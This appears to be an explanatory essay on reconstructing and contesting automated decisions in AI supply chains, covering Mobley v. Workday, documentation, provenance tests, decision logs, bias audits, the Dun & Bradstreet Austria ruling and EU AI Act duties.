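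Comparing scores by age or race could reveal such harms, but so far the plaintiffs have not managed to do this for age. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of May 29, 2026 on what evidence Workday must hand over. The court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday's standard contract says that the employers own the data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some of the outside organisations that the plaintiffs had ordered to provide data told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

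The court also allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's analysis, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, which seems to conflict with Maatman and colleagues' account. According to a 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday said it had no data on which groups the people in its evaluation data belonged to. In November 2026 the company pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, since the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages.

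Nobody has proved a harm in this case, so it is too early to say that opacity caused one. Opacity has clearly prolonged the dispute, but that opacity came more from contracts and legal privilege than from the complexity of any model. The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for the delay. According to an order published by Justia, they appear not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents for months after receiving them. In January 2026 the judge said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a group is set for March 9, 2027.

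### Whether software is easier to audit than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in their 2018 article *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that automated decisions make discrimination easier to find. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one applicant, may give a false reason, and can't judge the same CV again as if for the first time. An auditor can run a model on a record, change one fact and run it again, and can find out which outcome its makers chose to have it predict. This is roughly how reporters uncovered the penalty for women in Rotterdam's welfare fraud score.

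Studies of human decisions take much more effort. In the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that those with typically White names got about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The experiment showed discrimination among the employers as a group, but couldn't reliably show which ones discriminated or what would change their behaviour.

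Mullainathan also worked on the hospital study, and its contrast between the algorithm and the doctors supports his argument. The team traced the algorithm's bias to a single label, and training it on a different label removed most of the bias. They could measure whom the doctors enrolled but couldn't explain why the doctors corrected so little of the error, and there is no comparable way to fix the decisions of several hundred doctors.

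The argument depends on access to data, though. The hospital researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label, and the patients' race and later health. An auditor of a hiring product would need the equivalent, along with the employer's settings and the version of each component in use on the day of the decision. Rejected applicants have none of this. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, Workday's latest filings do not show whether its AI features scored him at all.

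## Ways to reconstruct a decision and detect a harm

Workday could settle whether its AI features scored Derek Mobley by looking up his applications in a log, provided that somebody kept one. Other questions about a decision need other kinds of record, and different companies hold them. These are the main missing facts in the case of the applicant whose two-column CV the extraction tool misread:

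| Missing fact | What could supply it | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data contained few two-column CVs | Dataset documentation | Extraction company |
| The hiring product contains an extraction tool | Component inventory | Every supplier |
| Which base model the tool came from | Inventory, or a test of the model's ancestry | Extraction company |
| The tool recorded one year of employment instead of seven | Decision log | Extraction company or scoring company |
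| Other people with such CVs also lose interviews | Outcome audit | Employer |

### Documentation and component inventories

Datasheets and model cards are two standard forms for documenting AI components. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes how a dataset's makers collected, filtered and labelled it. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives a model's intended uses and its test results, ideally for separate groups of people. Both contain only what the maker thinks worth mentioning. An engineer who deleted every CV that wouldn't convert cleanly into text might write "removed corrupted files", which would be true but wouldn't alert readers that CVs with a particular layout were missing.

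Many makers leave documentation forms blank. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Fewer than half of the models had a model card, though those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Limitations and evaluation were among the sections that makers skipped most often. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A licence is one of the easier facts to check, so records of filtering and labelling are probably no better.

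A component inventory lists what a product contains. For software, this is called a software bill of materials. SPDX, a common format for these inventories, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2024. A useful entry includes a component's name, supplier, version and hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an investigator can confirm that the model on a server today is the one that scored an applicant in April. A customer who rents a model doesn't have the file, so they must trust the supplier's version number.

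With an inventory, Cursor's customers would have seen the name Kimi K2.5 on the first day. But an inventory is complete only if every supplier lists its own suppliers, and many base-model developers don't.

### Testing a model for its ancestor

When a company won't name its base model, outsiders can sometimes identify it by giving the product and several candidate models the same text fragments to continue, then comparing the results. Fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but a fine-tuned model usually still agrees with its base more often than unrelated models do. Suppose a product picks the same next word as one candidate for 620 of 1,000 fragments, while the closest unrelated model agrees with that candidate on 500. The gap of 120 is more than five times the typical sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

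Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test of this kind in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* and tried it on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the family links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real links. The largest of these models had four billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the far larger models behind many commercial products. As with comparing weights, the tester first has to guess the right base model.

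The employer couldn't use this test, because its hiring product returns a score instead of free text. The extraction company could, but it already knows which base model it started from. The test is more useful for products that write text, such as Composer 2, or for a company that wants to check a supplier's claims.

### Decision logs

A log would probably help the applicant more than any other record. If it stored the scanned page, the extracted table, the score, the cut-off and the version of each component, anyone could find the mistake without interpreting a model. But several companies would each hold part of this log, so they would need a shared application number to match their entries.

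For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They distinguish records from a system, which show what it did, from records about it, which show how people designed, bought and tested it. The survey found that:

- 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand.
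- 15% thought their organisation was failing to record something that it should.
- 16% said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies.
- 23% had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping.

One respondent described colleagues who changed entries in bulk to meet their targets, then changed them back after the audit.

The respondents came from an online panel and reported on their own employers, and the researchers didn't inspect any logs. The 87% figure is therefore evidence that most of these organisations record something, but not that they could reconstruct a decision. The most common reason for keeping records, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve performance. A company with that aim might save its weekly error rate and delete the extracted tables. Full logs also hold a lot of personal data, and ten respondents named privacy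 and consent rules as an obstacle to automatic recording.

### What an agent's execution trace shows

For an AI agent, the log takes the form of an execution trace:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's state (its plan and working memory) at each step, a is an action, such as a call to an outside tool, and o is what the action returned. If a hiring agent searched for an applicant's name and read a page about somebody else, a full trace would contain the search and the page's address and text. It wouldn't show how the page led the model to lower the applicant's score, or what happened inside the search company's software. A trace may include the agent's written reasoning, but this is the model's own account and may not reflect how it reached the decision.

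Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared traces with feature explanations such as SHAP's. They collected traces from an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini as it attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. GPT-5 then read each trace, without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. The fault most closely linked to failure was losing track of the state of the task, for instance by relying on details that were out of date. The published rates imply these counts:

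| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lost track | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Agent did not | 25 | 9 | 73.5% |

The paper reports that this fault reduces the chance of success by 49%, which is a relative reduction; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. The figure comes from a small number of runs, and the success rates behind it don't match the paper's summary, which lists 28 successes and 22 failures.

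For the comparison, the researchers reduced each run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked misunderstanding the user's intent first and losing track second. Unlike the trace, which contains every step, such a ranking summarizes all 50 runs and can't show which step went wrong in any one run.

That conclusion seems right, but the test almost guarantees it, because the flags no longer contain the order of events. The study also doesn't report whether people agreed with GPT-5's labels, so it shows that traces allow a more specific diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is correct. A visible fault isn't always the cause of a failure. GPT-5 marked incorrect tool calls in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones.

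### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Some researchers think it is misguided to search for reasons inside a model. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people build or buy it for a purpose and must decide that it is good enough before they use it. He argues that even if nobody can follow a system's calculations, people can understand it through its design (its goal and its makers' choices and reasons) and through its inputs, outputs and effects, which anyone with access can test.

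Kroll draws on safety-critical engineering. Aircraft designers begin with properties that must always hold, such as a pilot's control moving the right surface of the wing, and they design and test the aircraft to guarantee them. For the extraction tool, one such property might be that the recorded years match the page, whatever its layout. Kroll would also have reviewers ask whether a pattern makes sense for the purpose. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans, but he thinks reviewers should reject that pattern because dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy. He is sceptical of a right to individual explanations because it neglects effects on whole groups and does little to change who has power over the system.

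The hospital algorithm and Rotterdam's model both fit this argument. Researchers found the algorithm's fault by comparing its scores with its purpose, and the city could have found its model's bias with a script it already had.

Kroll's argument is weaker when the design record is missing or split among several firms. He concedes that poorly documented development is "remarkably common", but says the resulting opacity is a choice and using inadequate technology is malpractice. Assigning blame this way may be fair, but it doesn't recover the missing record.

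In a supply chain, there may never have been a decision to record. The extraction company decided that its tool read CVs well enough, the scoring company decided that its formula worked if the facts it received were correct, and the employer decided that the product was good enough for hiring. Nobody decided that the tool read two-column CVs accurately enough to reject people automatically. The base-model company couldn't have judged this either, because it didn't know that its model would read CVs. Kroll's approach is a good guide to what a buyer should demand before using a product, but a later investigator may find that no company had the reasons Kroll assumes.

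### Finding a harm without finding its cause

An auditor can detect a harm without the design record by comparing outcomes by group. Suppose a product offers interviews to 55% of group A and 43% of group B. The second rate is 78% of the first, which fails the US regulators' 80% rule. If the auditor also reads a sample of CVs and finds that the two groups are equally qualified, the audit has established a harm. But it hasn't identified the cause, which could be biased ratings in the training data, a faulty extraction tool or an unusual scoring rule.

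If the companies kept logs, the auditor could look for the step at which the gap appears:

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified according to the CV, as read by a person | 60% | 60% |
| Qualified according to the extracted table | 57% | 45% |
| Score above the cut-off | 55% | 43% |
| Invited to an interview | 55% | 43% |

Nearly all the gap arises between the page and the table, so the investigation should focus on the extraction tool. The figures don't show why the tool does worse for group B, and finding out would require examining its training. This method also works less well when two components combine to cause a fault, which is why *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* recommends that auditors examine components together as well as separately.

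New York City has required outcome audits for automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must publish a summary comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. The audits don't have to cover age, the basis of the claims that have advanced furthest in Mobley's case.

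In July 2026 the EU made it easier to hold the data on group membership that such audits need. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, extends an existing permission to employers and other users of AI. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Those who use it also can't pass the data to other parties, which could cause problems in a supply chain. An employer could calculate the interview rates above, but it couldn't send applicants' ethnicities to the extraction company for the company to check its own tool.

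### Whether secrecy and explanation can coexist

Companies often refuse to explain decisions because the explanations could help a competitor copy the model. The competitor could submit thousands of made-up applications, collect the decisions and reasons, and train its own model on them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a method that gives true reasons while disclosing as little as possible about the model.

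The method is for models that consist of rules. Suppose a lender's rule refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, and a 19-year-old with an income of $4,000 applies. The lender could tell her, "We refused you because your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger." If 200 people in the lender's data had incomes below $5,000 and 30 of them were 20 or younger, adding the age condition would mean the explanation reveals the model's answer for 30 people instead of 200.

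Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition in the rule that applied. The program then adds the conditions that make the explanation describe as few people as possible, up to a maximum length. In tests with three kinds of simulated attacker, the method effectively protected the model.

The drawback is that the explanation can mislead the person who receives it. The 19-year-old would reasonably think that she might get the loan at 21, but the model never used her age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or younger and one for everyone else without changing any decision, and the explanation would then quote a real rule. This is logically correct, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. They would also tell her that the refusal may have other reasons, but this warns her only about missing reasons,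 not unnecessary ones. The explanation is not faithful in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't match what the model computed.

A better way to combine secrecy with explanation is to give different people different information. The applicant needs a correct reason that she can check, while a regulator or court can examine the model in confidence. EU law now takes roughly this approach.

### The right to an explanation after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

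A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the phone company's refusal.

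An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check the calculation. The court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

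The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must:

- describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data
- let the person understand which of their data the system used and how
- be concise and intelligible, which rules out simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step.

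Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its system. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't set a general rule that excludes such information from disclosure.

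The ruling doesn't mention post hoc explanation methods such as LIME or SHAP, but because it says "actually applied", a company that sends a plausible summary of something its model didn't do would probably breach it, as Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" may have. The ruling gives CK no practical way to check the company's account herself, so she depends on a regulator or court to do it. More than five years passed between her first victory in court and this judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

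A job applicant's first difficulty is finding out whom to ask. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, usually the employer. But the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A scoring company could therefore owe an explanation too, unless it only processes applications on the employer's instructions. If a recruiter seriously reviews each rejection, the decision may not be fully automated, so this right may not apply.

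### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include hiring, credit and welfare. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

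Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk product and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. If one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must supply documentation, access for testing, and details of "known limitations and failure modes". The 2026 amendments spelled out these items and made breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

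Both duties have gaps. An original maker can avoid the second duty by clearly stating that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't have to sign agreements, though suppliers of general-purpose models do. The text covers anyone whose component ends up in a high-risk product, but the maker of the hiring product can't sign an agreement with an extraction company it doesn't know exists.

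Under the current timetable, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026. But for uses such as hiring, the 2026 amendments postponed Article 25 and the rules that define which systems are high-risk to December 2, 2027. Article 86 therefore formally applies to a category whose definition doesn't yet apply, and an applicant probably can't rely on it before that date.

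Even then, many products will be exempt, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of the same product are exempt too. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring product indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

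If the applicant with the misread CV lived in the EU and all these duties applied, she could get the following:

| Duty | What it would give her | Who has the information | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to her own data | The record of "one year of employment" | Scoring company and extraction company | Why the record is wrong |
| GDPR, explanation of an automated decision | That six years instead of one would have got her an interview | Scoring company (formula) and employer (cut-off) | Which company made the mistake |
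| AI Act, Article 86 | That a score led to her rejection, and that length of employment was a main element | Employer, with help from the hiring-product company | How the tool read her CV |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Nothing directly, but the hiring-product company might learn that the tool struggles with two-column pages | Extraction company, if it has noticed | Whether that problem affected her |

The right to check one's data, the oldest and simplest of these rights, would help her most, because seeing "one year" in her record would let her demand a correction. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* treated it as separate from the right to an explanation, so she should ask for both. The employer may not hold the extracted table, though, and would then have to get it from the suppliers.

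### Recourse and repair

Knowing the reason for a decision doesn't undo it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes four responses to a harm in an AI supply chain. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it happens. For this applicant, they would require different companies:

- **Recourse:** the employer sets the automatic rejection aside and has a person read her CV.
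- **Repair:** the extraction company fixes the tool, and the scoring company recalculates her score as 0.65.
- **Reparation:** someone pays her for the lost opportunity. She would have to show that she might have got the job, and the companies could each blame another.
- **Prevention:** the hiring-product company tests its product on CVs with unusual layouts before selling it, and again after every update.

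The employer can offer recourse on its own, without knowing what went wrong. Repair is harder because the employer has no contract with the extraction company. It can only complain to the hiring-product company, which would have to pass the complaint on. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that large business customers can have real influence over suppliers, while individuals mostly have it only collectively. The hiring-product company may therefore not pass on a complaint from a small employer.

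Most of the other people the tool harmed will never complain, because they don't know it misread their CVs. Suppose it processed 100,000 applications, 2,000 of them with two-column CVs. If the companies kept the scanned pages and the versions of their software, they could run those 2,000 through the corrected tool for $40, at two cents each, and see whose scores now pass. If they deleted the pages when the vacancies closed, as privacy rules may require, the fix would help only future applicants.
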